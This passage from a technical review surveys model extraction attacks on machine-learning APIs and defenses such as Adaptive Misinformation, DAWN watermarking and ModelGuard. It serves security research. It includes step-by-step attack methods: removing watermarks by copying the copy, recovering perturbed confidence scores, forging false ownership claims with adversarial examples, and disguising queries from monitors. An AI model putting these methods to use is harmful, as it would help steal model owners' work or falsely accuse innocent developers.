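Both defenses give accurate answers to familiar inputs, so they should offer almost no protection against an attacker who has plenty of such inputs. Kariyappa's papers don't test this case, but their seed attacks are similar. In the original seed attack, EDM lowered the accuracy of the copied digit model from 88.5% to 79.0%, a much smaller loss than the 39 points with Knockoff Nets. The copied clothing model lost less than one point. On the other data sets, the seed attacks produced poor copies even without a defense.

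Familiar images are also the most useful ones for training a copy. Chen and colleagues found that training images whose activations were close to their class's average produced better classifiers than images farther from it. QUEEN therefore also limits what a client can learn from familiar queries. Once a client's queries have covered a set share of the region around a class's average, QUEEN returns scores designed to push the copy's training backward. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on these scores reached 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, but an attacker who estimated the original scores got back to 84.2%. The defense lowered the API's own accuracy by 2.7 points. QUEEN tracks each client's queries separately, so it is vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

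An attacker who has no familiar data and selects the most ordinary-looking of the available queries may get a worse copy. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* tests this on a text classifier. When the attacker's queries made up 5% of the traffic, choosing less suspicious ones reduced the detection rate from 84% to 70% but also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. The detector in this experiment examines many queries together, so the result is only indirect evidence about AM.

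### Attackers who keep only confident answers

An attacker who knows that AM gives true answers only when the main model is confident could discard every answer with a low top score. Kariyappa and Qureshi discuss this attack but do not test it. They argue that it would take many more queries, since few of the attacker's images get true answers. If one in 20 did, collecting 50,000 true answers would take a million queries, which a company could easily have afforded at 2018 prices.

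The filter works only if the second model's answers are less confident than the main model's. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore suggest making the wrong answers more confident, or the true ones less so, until the top scores of both look alike. This might defeat the filter, but it would also make confidence scores useless to honest clients. They acknowledge that AM is already unsuitable for clients who use confidence scores in further processing.

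EDM doesn't have this weakness, because all its answers come from real classifiers and an attacker can't tell from a low score which one was used. The attacker might still keep only confident answers, assuming the five models agree on those images. Kariyappa and colleagues did not test this either.

### Honest clients with unusual images

Both of Kariyappa's papers measure the API's accuracy only on the victim models' test sets, which come from the same collections as the training images. Neither paper includes an experiment with an honest client whose images differ from the training data.

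Suppose a hospital starts using a new camera to photograph retinas, and the main model's top score for a typical picture drops from 0.95 to 0.60. If the model is still right 60% of the time, a doctor could use its answers with caution. But with a threshold of 0.7, AM would use the second model for most of these pictures, and the owner has trained that model to avoid the correct diagnosis. Accuracy could fall from 60% to nearly zero, and the doctor would get no warning if the owner had also made the wrong answers look as confident as the correct ones.

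A small average loss of accuracy can hide this kind of harm. In the test by Tang's group, AM lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 1.3 points. If the model would have classified half of the images below the threshold correctly, the whole loss fell on roughly 2.6% of the images, and the API gave wrong answers for nearly all of them. The service would be useless to a client who sends mostly such images.

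EDM might do less damage, since none of its models is trained to be wrong. But if all five label an unusual image differently, at most one can be right, so the API would be correct on average for no more than 20% of such images. Two similar pictures from the same patient could also get different diagnoses.

Refusing unfamiliar images openly is safer. The hospital would then know to use another method. An attacker would also know which queries had failed, but would have paid for them and received no training data. Wrong answers protect the model better than refusals only if the attacker can't recognize and discard them, and in that case honest clients probably can't recognize them either.

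## Watermarking answers and proving that a model is a copy

An owner can also accept the risk of copying and prepare to prove afterward that a model is a copy. The usual tool is a watermark, a secret quirk that a copy inherits but an independently trained model doesn't have.

Researchers had already developed watermarks against thieves who copy the model file itself. The owner adds a trigger set, a collection of inputs with deliberately wrong labels, to the training data. For example, a bird classifier might learn to assign 100 abstract patterns to particular species. If a rival's classifier gives those patterns the same labels, it almost certainly came from the same file.

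A model copied by extraction may lack this kind of watermark, because the attacker trains a new network on the victim's answers to queries the attacker chose. If the queries are photographs of birds, the answers contain no trace of the abstract patterns. *DynaMarks* (Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues, 2022) explains that the copy learns the victim's decision boundaries only in the region the queries cover, and the watermark lies outside that region.

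### Planting wrong answers

In *DAWN*, Sebastian Szyller and colleagues addressed this problem with a system called Dynamic Adversarial Watermarking of Neural Networks, which sits between the model and its clients and answers a small share of all queries wrongly. It doesn't try to distinguish attackers from customers. An attacker who trains on the answers also trains on the wrong ones, and a large network has enough spare capacity to memorize them.

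DAWN processes each query as follows:

1. Compute a keyed hash of the input. This is a 256-bit number that looks random but is always the same for the same input and secret key.
2. Read the first 128 bits as a number. If it is below r × 2¹²⁸, where r is the share of wrong answers the owner wants, go to step 3. Otherwise, return the model's true scores.
3. Use the other 128 bits as the key for a shuffle that reassigns the highest scores to different classes, and return the result.
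4. Record the input and the wrong answer under the client's name.

Suppose the model gives a photograph scores of 0.73 for sparrow, 0.20 for finch and 0.05 for wren. After the shuffle, the API might return 0.05 for sparrow, 0.73 for finch and 0.20 for wren. The values are the same, so the false answer looks as confident as a true one. A 128-bit key has enough possible values to cover every order of up to 34 classes, since 34 classes have about 3.0 × 10³⁸ orders and 2¹²⁸ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

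The recorded inputs and answers form a separate trigger set for each client. Clients send different queries, so a match also identifies whose answers the attacker used. An attacker can't expose a planted answer by repeating a query or sending it from a second account, because the hash depends only on the input and the key, so the answer stays the same. BDPL, which adds noise near the decision boundary, had to store old answers to achieve this consistency.

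### Near-identical queries

Changing one pixel of a picture changes its hash, so an attacker could send each picture with a slightly altered version and discard both if the answers differ. Chakraborty's group lists this as a weakness of DAWN.

To prevent this, Szyller's group proposed that DAWN hash a coarse description of the picture, taken from a middle layer of the victim model, instead of the picture itself. The owner runs the training images through the model and finds the median of each activation in that layer. For a new query, DAWN replaces each activation with 1 if it is above its median and 0 if below. Two nearly identical pictures usually produce the same list of ones and zeros, and so the same hash.

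The researchers tested the mapping only on handwritten digits. They took 10,000 images, 121 of which had planted answers, and sent ten altered versions of each. For images with planted answers, between 74% and 93% of the altered versions kept both the original's mapping and its label from the model, depending on the size of the change. The researchers concluded that most of the watermark would survive.

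However, these percentages are for single altered images. An attacker who sends all ten versions and discards a picture at the first disagreement would catch more of the planted answers. The attacker would lose little good data, because across all 10,000 images fewer than 1% of the altered versions disagreed with the original. The extraction experiments didn't use the mapping, so they don't show how DAWN performs against an attacker who sends altered versions.

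### How many wrong answers a proof requires

A copy doesn't memorize every planted answer, so the test has to allow some mismatches. It also has to be almost impossible for an unrelated model to pass by accident. If the model has m classes and an unrelated model matches each planted answer with probability 1/m, its chance of passing a test with T trigger inputs is

P = Σ C(T, i) · ((m − 1)/m)^i · (1/m)^(T − i)

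Here i is the number of mismatches, the sum runs from 0 to the largest number allowed, and C(T, i) is the number of ways to choose which i inputs differ. The next table applies the formula to a model with ten classes when half of the answers may differ.

| Trigger inputs | Matches needed | Chance for one trigger set | Expected false matches among a million trigger sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 in 600 | 1,600 |
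| 20 | 10 | 1 in 140,000 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 |
| 109 | 55 | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The last column matters because the owner may not know which client made the copy and may have to try every trigger set. Szyller's group assumed a million clients and wanted to keep the total chance of a false match below 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. This requires 109 trigger inputs.

The owner then estimates how many queries an attacker needs for a useful copy. For a digit classifier, the researchers used 25,600, so the API has to answer 109/25,600 = 0.43% of queries wrongly. This lowers its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.7%. Models with more classes need fewer planted answers because accidental matches are rarer:

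| Victim | Classes | Queries for a copy | Trigger inputs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 25,600 | 109 | 0.43% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 43 | 25,520 | 47 | 0.18% |
| CIFAR10, large network | 10 | 100,000 | 109 | 0.11% |
| Objects (Caltech256) | 256 | 100,000 | 27 | 0.03% |

The hash produces an average of 109 planted answers, so an attacker may receive somewhat fewer. With 99, the expected number of false matches among a million clients would still be only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

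The assumption that unrelated models match with probability 1/m seems cautious when the accuser is honest, because a good model usually gives the correct label and the planted label is usually wrong. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained several independent CIFAR-10 models and found that the highest match with an honest DAWN trigger set was 1%, compared with the assumed 10%.

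### Registration and the judge's test

A list of inputs and wrong answers proves nothing if the owner could have written it after seeing the rival's model. Anyone with access to both models can find inputs on which their answers differ and present the rival's answers as a watermark. DAWN therefore requires the owner to register the evidence in advance on a timestamped public board, such as a blockchain.

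The owner publishes only a cryptographic hash of the model and of each trigger set. A hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but the owner can't change the contents later without changing the hash. Each client's trigger set gets its own entry, linked to the model's entry, and the owner can add updated entries as the client sends more queries.

When the owner suspects a copy, a trusted judge receives the victim model and the trigger set in confidence and does the following:

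1. Hash the trigger set and find the matching entry on the board.
2. Hash the victim model and check that the entry names the same model.
3. Check that the owner registered the model before the trigger set.
4. Send the trigger inputs to the suspect's API and check that fewer than half of the answers differ from the planted ones.
5. Run the trigger inputs through the victim model and check that its true labels all differ from the planted ones.

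If every check succeeds, the judge declares the suspect model a copy. The accused can appeal by handing it over and showing an earlier registration. An independent developer who never registered a model cannot appeal this way.

An attacker might try to recognize the judge's queries. The attacker still has the pictures used for the extraction and can look up each incoming query in a table of their hashes, which takes about 30 to 44 milliseconds. If the query matches, the copy can give a different answer. The judge can prevent exact matches by adding a little noise to the trigger inputs, which forces the attacker to search for the most similar picture instead. Comparing one query with 100,000 pictures took the researchers more than seven seconds, but they compared the pictures one by one, and a search index would probably be much faster. At a moderate noise level, all six copies they tested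 still repeated more than half of the planted answers, though two exceeded half by less than two percentage points.

### Whether copies repeat the planted answers

Szyller's group attacked three small networks with the seed attack by Juuti's group. They attacked three large networks with Knockoff Nets, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs for each. The table gives the copies' accuracy and the share of planted answers they repeated.

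| Attack | Victim | Accuracy without DAWN | Accuracy with DAWN | Planted answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Digits | 95.0% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Seeds | Traffic signs | 61.0% | 61.4% | 98% |
| Seeds | CIFAR10 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 71% |
| Knockoff Nets | Traffic signs | 97.4% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Knockoff Nets | CIFAR10 | 88.3% | 88.4% | 100% |
| Knockoff Nets | Objects | 72.7% | 72.0% | 94% |

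(Elsewhere, the paper gives 73% instead of 100% for the larger traffic sign model.) The judge's test, which needs only half of the answers to match, would have identified all six copies, but these attackers did nothing to avoid the watermark. Except on digits, the planted answers barely affected the copies' accuracy, so DAWN doesn't prevent anyone from making a good copy.

### Getting rid of the watermark

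Regularization techniques can keep a network from memorizing odd examples by favoring general patterns during training. The researchers tested regularization with 250 planted answers and an attacker who had the victim's entire training set. A medium-sized CIFAR10 copy normally reached 79% accuracy and repeated 92% of the planted answers. With dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, it reached 77% accuracy and repeated 25% of them.

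Szyller's group responds that with 250 trigger inputs, the proof would still be reliable if the judge allowed 80% of the answers to differ. Their formula doesn't support this for a service with a million clients. With ten classes, an unrelated model would pass such a test about once in 600,000 tries, so one or two of the million trigger sets would match it by accident. The lower standard would be adequate only if the owner already suspected a particular client, or if unrelated models match as rarely as Liu's group found.

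Regularization worked less well on larger networks. Large copies of the traffic sign and CIFAR10 classifiers still repeated at least 70% of the planted answers. The attacker also needs labeled test images to find a good setting, because the copy's accuracy can vary widely during training.

Pruning, which sets some of a network's parameters to zero, usually ruined the copy before it removed enough of the watermark. It worked well in one case, the larger traffic sign copy, where removing half of the parameters cut the share of planted answers the copy repeated from 73% to 33% but lowered its accuracy only from 97.7% to 97.4%.

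An attacker can also discard some answers at random. Suppose the attacker needs 25,600 answers to copy the digit classifier but collects 57,000 and discards 55% of them. The trigger set then has about 242 inputs, and the copy was trained on 109 of them, or 45%. The judge's test fails because fewer than half match.

The researchers consider this unrealistic because relevant data are scarce, but a Knockoff Nets attacker can use almost any photographs. At 2018 prices, the additional 31,400 queries would have cost $31 to $63. A better answer is for a judge to consider the probability of the matches instead of applying a fixed limit of one half. An unrelated model would match 109 of 242 planted answers with a probability below 10⁻⁴³, so the evidence would still be overwhelming.

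Spreading queries over many accounts doesn't remove the watermark, but it splits the trigger set into pieces that may be too small to prove that a model is a copy. DAWN can compensate by planting more wrong answers. In the paper's example, DAWN would need to plant wrong answers in just under 1% of the object classifier's responses to handle 35 cooperating accounts. For the digit classifier, it would need 15%.

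The accounts that Anthropic linked to Moonshot in 2026 made only 56 requests each. If 0.43% of answers were planted, about one in five of these accounts would have received one. If the model's owner can link the accounts, it can pool their trigger sets, and the attacker gains nothing from splitting requests among them.

### Copying the copy

The most effective attack is a second extraction. The attacker sends 100,000 new photographs to the first copy and trains a second copy on its answers. This incurs no API fees, and the first copy returns its predictions unaltered. The trigger inputs aren't among the new photographs, so the second copy isn't trained on them and doesn't learn the watermark. Older watermarks fail to survive extraction for the same reason. Alternatively, the attacker can fine-tune the first copy by continuing to train it on the new answers.

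| Victim | First copy's accuracy | Second copy's accuracy | Planted answers repeated | Fine-tuned copy's accuracy | Planted answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 97.7% | 97.3% | 18% | 97.2% | 8% |
| CIFAR10 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 12% | 84.9% | 17% |
| Objects | 72.0% | 71.0% | 10% | 70.8% | 23% |

None of these models would fail the judge's test, and all are still useful. The seed attack's second copies repeated only 3% to 11% of the planted answers, but they were much less accurate, at 30% to 49%. *DAWN* therefore acknowledges that it can't stop attackers with unlimited natural images, although its closing summary still describes copies of copies as unusable.

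For models with many classes, some evidence may remain. The fine-tuned object classifier repeated seven of 31 planted answers. If an unrelated model matched each with probability 1/256, it would match seven or more with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The real probability may be higher, because the shuffle chooses among the classes to which the victim model gave the highest probabilities, and another classifier may also rate those classes highly. The owner would need to test independent models to find out.

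In a broader comparison, *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven watermarking schemes, including DAWN, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They counted an attack as successful if the resulting model was nearly as accurate as the original and no longer had the watermark. Every scheme failed against at least one attack. No single published attack removed every watermark, but some combinations of attacks did.

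### Accusing an innocent developer

These tests measure whether someone who copied a model can escape detection. Liu and colleagues asked whether a dishonest owner could win a case against someone who had copied nothing. The calculation behind the 109 trigger inputs assumes that an unrelated model matches the planted answers only by chance, but an accuser can arrange for it to match much more often.

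The method uses adversarial examples, which often fool several models trained for the same task. Against DAWN, the accuser proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model on data similar to the suspect's, and several more to represent other developers' models.
2. Choose some images and use DAWN's hash and shuffle to get a wrong label for each.
3. Alter each image slightly until the accuser's models give it that label.
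4. Discard any image whose hash has changed. With DAWN's mapping, more than 88% of the images passed this check.
5. Register the altered images as queries from a client.

The accuser doesn't need access to the suspect model and can register the evidence before that model exists, so the time stamps don't prevent the fraud. Step 5 of the judge's test requires the accuser's own model to disagree with the planted labels, but the accuser can meet this requirement by training that model to classify the images correctly after making them.

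Liu's group made 100 trigger inputs for each test and compared the results with two limits. The middle limit is the average match of unrelated models and genuine copies, and the strict limit is the lowest match of any genuine copy. In the cases below, the suspect model and the accuser's model were trained on different data, and at least the first two pairs also had different architectures.

| Suspect model | False match with DAWN | Middle limit | Strict limit |
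|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.3% | 38.5% | 76.0% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 87.6% | 42.5% | 82.0% |
| Amazon's face analysis service, Rekognition | 68.0% | 26.0% | 45.0% |

Every claim exceeded the middle limit and DAWN's own limit of one half. All except the CIFAR-10 claim also exceeded the strict limit, and even that one did when the two models shared an architecture or training data. Making the images took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the additional models. Even a main model with 75.0% accuracy was enough for the accuser to exceed the middle limits against a CIFAR-10 suspect with 86.3% accuracy.

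A judge could train several independent models and reject any trigger set for which they also give the expected answers. This would catch the images above, which work on most models. But an accuser could query the judge's models to learn how to make images that avoid them, so the judge would have to limit or charge for claims. Clients could also sign their queries to stop an owner from altering them later, but an accuser could still recruit a client to submit altered images. Liu and colleagues leave an efficient general solution as an open problem.

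### Watermarks that leave the answers alone

Entangled watermarks, a scheme by Jia and colleagues, change how the owner trains the model instead of changing the API's answers. The owner adds a small pattern to training images of one class and labels them as another class. For example, sparrows with a small checkered square in one corner are labeled "crow". With ordinary training, a network would learn this exception separately from its main task, and an attacker who never sends images with the square wouldn't copy it.

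Jia's group therefore added a term to the training loss that pushes the network to represent marked sparrows and ordinary crows similarly, using the same internal features for both. A copy that learns to recognize crows from the victim's answers tends to pick up those features, along with the response to the checkered square. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it marked sparrows and counts how many it labels as crows.

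Honest clients receive no planted errors, which is the main advantage over DAWN. However, training takes about twice as much computation, according to Chakraborty and colleagues, and the model's accuracy falls sharply if the owner chooses the training settings poorly. The watermark also can't identify who copied the model, because every client gets the same one.

The watermark also does not always carry over to the copy. When Liu's group made copies by fine-tuning the victim on its own answers, the lowest match was 64% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on the ImageNet classes, but only 2% on face images, below the 3.7% match of an unrelated model. Lukas's group included entangled watermarks among the schemes that did not withstand all the attacks, and Liu's group used them to make successful false claims.

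In *Exposing Model Theft* (2023), Tang, Wigington and colleagues pursued the same goal by training the victim to memorize the watermark in its final decision layers. They report that this makes copies more likely to inherit it. Chakraborty's group left the victim's training unchanged and hid a pattern in the confidence scores. When the top score falls within a secret range, their API moves a random amount of it to another class, chosen according to secret probabilities. A copy trained on the scores learns the same pattern. The change can preserve the top label, but an attacker who trains only on labels would avoid the watermark, as with other defenses that alter only the scores.

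Text APIs have more room for harmless changes, because a language model can usually express the same thing in several ways. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model slightly favors words from one half. A copy trained on enough of this text may inherit the preference. If 52% of 10,000 words come from the favored half instead of the expected 50%, the excess is four standard deviations, which is hard to explain by chance. An attacker can weaken the signal by paraphrasing the text with another model before training. In 2026, Ma and colleagues also used their method of rewriting reasoning traces to plant watermarks in student models, and could detect them with almost no false alarms. However, a match shows only that the suspect model learned from watermarked text, which its developer may have found on the public web instead of extracting it through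 the API.

### What a proof is worth to an owner

The judge in these experiments and most of the system around the judge are hypothetical. DAWN depends on developers registering their models, but in 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a time stamp. Without a time stamp, an honest developer can't show that their model came first, and a dishonest accuser can tailor the evidence to a model that is already on the market.

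Anthropic's account evidence against the companies it accused of copying Claude shows who collected the answers, while a watermark would show that someone trained on them. A watermark match would be far more convincing if account records already pointed to the same company. On its own, a successful DAWN test is a good reason to investigate, but given the work by Liu's group, it shouldn't be treated as proof of copying.

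Collecting this evidence requires giving honest clients some wrong answers. At a rate of 0.43%, a clinic that submits 10,000 scans would receive about 43 false diagnoses, most of which the model would otherwise have gotten right. The clinic would not catch them by sending doubtful cases to a doctor or by submitting the same scan twice. Unlike the model's ordinary mistakes, these errors would be deliberate, and the model's owner would have a record of each one.

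Chakraborty and colleagues say planted errors can be unacceptable in cancer diagnosis and malware detection. Malware detection is particularly difficult because it often has only two classes, which makes accidental matches more likely. If a quarter of the answers may differ, the formula above requires about 425 trigger inputs for a million clients, or 1.7% of 25,600 queries. DAWN also gives every client the same reply to the same input, so a malicious file that it labels as harmless would get past all of them.

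## Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it

The early defenses usually did well against the attacks their designers chose and worse against the next group's. An owner can check a claimed defense in this order:

1. Fix what the attacker has: the query images, the copy's architecture, the number of queries and any knowledge of the defense.
2. Include an attacker who ignores the scores and trains on labels alone.
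3. Tell the attacker how the defense works.
4. Measure what honest clients lose at the same settings.
5. Compare the copy with the best model the attacker could build without the API.

The first step matters because results depend heavily on the query images and the task. Adaptive Misinformation (AM) protected a flower classifier in its designers' test far better than it protected an object classifier in a test by Tang and colleagues. Tang's group chose to favor the attacker by giving it the victim's architecture and a network already trained on ImageNet. A defense that works against such an attacker should also work against one with fewer advantages.

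Orekondy's group had treated training on labels alone as a rough lower limit on what an attacker can achieve. Tang's group found that an attacker can do better even when the API returns only labels. Their attacker sent three randomly cropped or mirrored versions of each photograph and averaged the answers. If two versions are labeled "sparrow" and one "finch", the average is 0.67 sparrow and 0.33 finch, which restores some of the missing information about confidence. This raised the copy's accuracy from 49.1% to 53.3% on birds and from 55.5% to 61.2% on CIFAR-100, but required three times as many queries.

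Cryptographers usually assume that an enemy knows everything about a system except the key. The same assumption makes sense here because anyone can read about a published defense. Mei and colleagues considered an attacker who knows that their detector examines each account's latest queries as a group, and who therefore mixes in ordinary-looking pictures. Suppose a group passes if at least 5% of its pictures look ordinary, and the attacker has 1,000 such pictures. If the detector examines eight queries at a time, each group needs one ordinary picture, so 8,000 queries get through. If it examines 100 at a time, each group needs five, so 20,000 get through. Small groups are therefore safer, but the detector needed groups of 256 to work well on CIFAR-100.

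The designer can't anticipate every such trick. *Model Privacy* (2025), a theoretical framework for judging defenses, therefore separates attackers whose strategies are known from those whose strategies are unknown, and looks for worst-case guarantees against the second group.

The fourth step prevents a designer from reporting how well a defense works at one setting and how little it affects legitimate users at another. PRADA, for example, caught the random-class attack on traffic signs only at a detection threshold that also caused many false alarms for cars approaching a sign.

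The last step shows whether the API is still worth attacking. Suppose a defense limits the copy of a bird classifier to 55% accuracy. An attacker who could reach 60% by labeling a few thousand photographs by hand would no longer have a reason to steal the model, but one who could reach only 30% that way would still gain from attacking the API. Mei's group assumes that attackers have little or no data like the victim's, since those with plenty would not need to steal the model.

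### Recovering the original scores

Lee's group had tried, with little success, to train a small network that turns the scores from reverse sigmoid back into the originals. D-DAE, an attack that Yanjiao Chen and colleagues presented in 2023, developed this idea further and added a way to find out which defense an API uses. In outline, the attacker does the following:

1. Train several small "shadow" models on public images to stand in for the victim.
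2. Apply known defenses to the shadow models' scores, and store each altered answer with its original.
3. Train a detector to recognize from a set of answers whether an API alters its scores, and how.
4. Train a second network to turn altered scores back into the originals.
5. Query the victim, identify its defense, restore the scores and train the copy on them.

*Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes an attack with the same two parts, detection and recovery. It reports that the attack improved the accuracy of copied models by up to 82.42% against four defenses and showed promising results against unknown defenses in commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++.

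Tang's group used only the recovery part of D-DAE because they assumed the attacker already knew the defense. They also designed an attack based on Bayesian estimation. The attacker builds a table of possible original scores and calculates what the defense would return for each. For every answer from the API, the attacker looks up the original scores that would have produced it and trains the copy on their average. If the defense adds fresh random noise each time, the attacker first repeats the query and averages the answers.

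The earlier reverse sigmoid example shows why this works. The formula turned (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) into (0.662, 0.167, 0.172). Three other sets of scores, approximately (0.88, 0.03, 0.09), (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) and (0.86, 0.06, 0.08), produce the same output. The attacker can't tell which of the four is right, but their average is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The average's distance from the true scores is 0.06, compared with 0.48 for the scores the API returned.

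The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of Knockoff Nets copies. For reverse sigmoid and MAD, Tang's group kept the top label correct and limited the distance from the true scores to about 1.0.

| Victim's data set | Copy, no defense | Defense | Scores used as returned | D-DAE | Bayesian attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 83.0 | Reverse sigmoid | 76.9 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| | | MAD | 66.2 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
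| | | AM | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.8 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 71.3 | Reverse sigmoid | 57.7 | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| | | MAD | 49.9 | 60.9 | 71.2 |
| | | AM | 52.1 | 39.1 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0 | Reverse sigmoid | 62.8 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| | | MAD | 59.4 | 63.1 | 65.3 |
| | | AM | 63.5 | 61.9 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3 | Reverse sigmoid | 84.9 | 85.6 | 86.6 |
| | | MAD | 83.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 |
| | | AM | 82.8 | 77.3 | 87.1 |

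The Bayesian attack brought every copy to within 0.8 points of the accuracy it reached without a defense. A real attacker would probably do less well, because the researchers built the attack's table of possible scores using the victim's true scores, which a real attacker doesn't have. A complete table would be impossibly large, so they used a million entries, 20 for each query, drawn from near the true scores.

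Tang and colleagues respond that their attacker doesn't know which entries belong to which picture, and that they spread the entries widely. This may not be enough for AM. Its false answers need not contain any trace of the true scores, but a table built around those scores could still link the two.

D-DAE doesn't need this help, so its results better show what an attacker can do with public data. It recovered most of the accuracy that the copy of the object classifier had lost to MAD, but on birds, MAD and reverse sigmoid each still lowered the copy's accuracy by about ten points. Against AM, D-DAE made three of the four copies worse.

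MAD also held up better against an attack that started from 1,000 seed images. That attack's copy of the object classifier reached 63.2% accuracy without a defense and 8.5% with MAD. The Bayesian attack raised the copy's accuracy under MAD to only 36.3%. Seed attacks use the copy to choose new queries, so errors in an early copy probably make later queries less useful.

### ModelGuard

ModelGuard, the defense Tang's group proposed, has two versions. ModelGuard-W looks for the most misleading scores that stay within a distance limit and keep the top label correct. It assumes the attacker will train on the returned scores with little or no change.

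ModelGuard-S instead gives many different predictions the same answer, so that the attacker can't tell them apart. It keeps a list of stored answers for each label and processes a query as follows:

1. Compute the true scores and find the list for the top label.
2. Go through the list from the oldest entry to the newest, and return the first answer within the distance limit.
3. If there is none, add the true scores to the end of the list and return them.

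Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the first sparrow has scores of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). The API stores and returns them. A second sparrow with scores of (0.60, 0.15, 0.25) is 0.30 away from the first, so the API returns the first sparrow's scores. A third with (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) is 0.54 away from the first, so the API stores its scores as a new entry.

The order of the list matters because the API returns the oldest suitable entry, so its answer to a given picture never changes. Returning the closest entry instead would leak information. A picture with scores of (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) is within the limit of both entries but slightly closer to the newer one, so an attacker who sent it before and after the third sparrow would get two different answers and could infer that the true scores lie between them. The researchers tested this weaker rule by sending 50,000 pictures twice. Between 393 and 2,443 answers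 changed, and averaging the two answers to those pictures cut the error in the estimated scores by 31% to 46%.

Tang and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any attacker can recover the scores. For N answers from a model with C classes, the expected total squared error is at least

(NC / 2πe) · e^(2h/NC)

where h is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the true scores remain once the attacker has seen the answers. A larger distance limit puts more predictions into each group, which increases h and therefore the error that no method can remove.

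The next table compares the defenses at a limit of 1.0 for both versions of ModelGuard. "Strongest attack" means the best result from any attack the researchers tried.

| Defense and attack | Objects | Birds | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, strongest attack | 83.0 | 71.3 | 66.0 | 87.9 |
| ModelGuard-W, scores used as returned | 56.0 | 32.1 | 53.1 | 75.1 |
| ModelGuard-W, strongest attack | 80.8 | 67.7 | 62.5 | 85.6 |
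| ModelGuard-S, strongest attack | 75.2 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 85.4 |
| Labels only, strongest attack | 75.8 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 86.2 |

ModelGuard-W illustrates why a defense should be tested against an attacker who knows it. On bird images, the copy's accuracy more than doubled when the attacker tried to recover the original scores. Without that step, ModelGuard-W had looked like the best defense by far.

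ModelGuard-S protected the models about as well as returning only labels, while giving clients some information about the model's confidence. To see whether this information was useful, the researchers used the highest score to detect pictures that fit none of the model's classes. With labels alone, a client can only guess, which gives an AUC of 0.5. With ModelGuard-S, the AUC stayed at 0.8 or above for limits up to 0.75, and in most cases above 0.7 for limits up to 1.5. The defense adds almost no computing time. Its advantage is small for a ten-class model, because an attacker can make a good copy of one from labels alone.

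### A theoretical limit on watching queries

Detectors have a different problem, because an attacker may be able to disguise the queries. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) showed how to learn from queries while an observer who sees every query and answer learns almost nothing.

Suppose a model returns 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The bits that count are the second and the fifth, but the attacker doesn't know this. To test the second bit, the attacker could send 01000, but a monitor might notice such an artificial query. The attacker can disguise it in these steps:

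1. Send random inputs. Two of them are 11010 and 00111, and the model answers 1 to both.
2. Secretly choose these two and combine them, writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree. This gives 11101.
3. Flip a random bit, here the first, to get the mask 01101.
4. Combine the mask with 01000 in the same way and send the result, 00101. The model answers 1.
5. Remove the effect of the two random inputs. Their answers were 1 and 1, which cancel out, so the answer to 01000 must be 1 and the second bit counts.

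The flipped bit did no harm because the model doesn't use the first bit. Flipping a bit the model does use would have made the result wrong, so the method relies on such collisions being rare.

A monitor could find a five-bit mask by trying every combination of earlier inputs, but with hundreds of bits the search becomes the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN), which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. An input such as 00101 would then look random to the monitor. Canetti and Karchmer extended the technique to decision trees, where a single answer is too noisy to decode but the attacker can combine many.

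Ari Karchmer applied this to extraction in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defense, such as PRADA, tries to identify attackers by analyzing the distribution of their queries. It is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops attackers from copying the model. Karchmer proved that, for models that a moderate-size decision tree can represent, no efficient observational defense is both sound and complete, even in a basic sense of "complete". The proof assumes that LPN remains hard even given a very large (subexponential) amount of computing time. The disguised queries work against every defense of this type without being adapted to it.

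The theorem leaves several possibilities open:

- **Structured inputs.** The disguised queries resemble random inputs, which a filter for traffic signs would refuse. Karchmer extended the method to inputs whose features are independent but not equally likely to be 0 or 1, though only for models that depend on very few features. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent.
- **Models that are hard to learn.** If a defense forces every client to behave like an honest one, and nobody can efficiently learn the model from honest queries, the model is provably safe. This is little comfort to the owner of an image classifier, who trained it on labeled photographs and so has shown that such learning is possible.
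- **Other kinds of defense.** The theorem doesn't cover identity checks or altered answers. But Canetti and Karchmer also describe learners who hide test questions with known answers among their queries, so that someone who changes the answers is likely to get caught.

### Combining defenses

Since each defense has gaps, an owner might use several. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists integrated defenses as one of its four main categories, along with detection, prevention and ownership verification.

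Combining defenses works best when each covers a different attack. PRADA catches altered seed images, while the filter in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* catches unrelated photographs. Together they would stop both attacks, but not an attacker who has relevant photographs. Combining detectors also increases false alarms. If one detector wrongly flags 7% of honest queries and another flags 5%, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag almost 12%.

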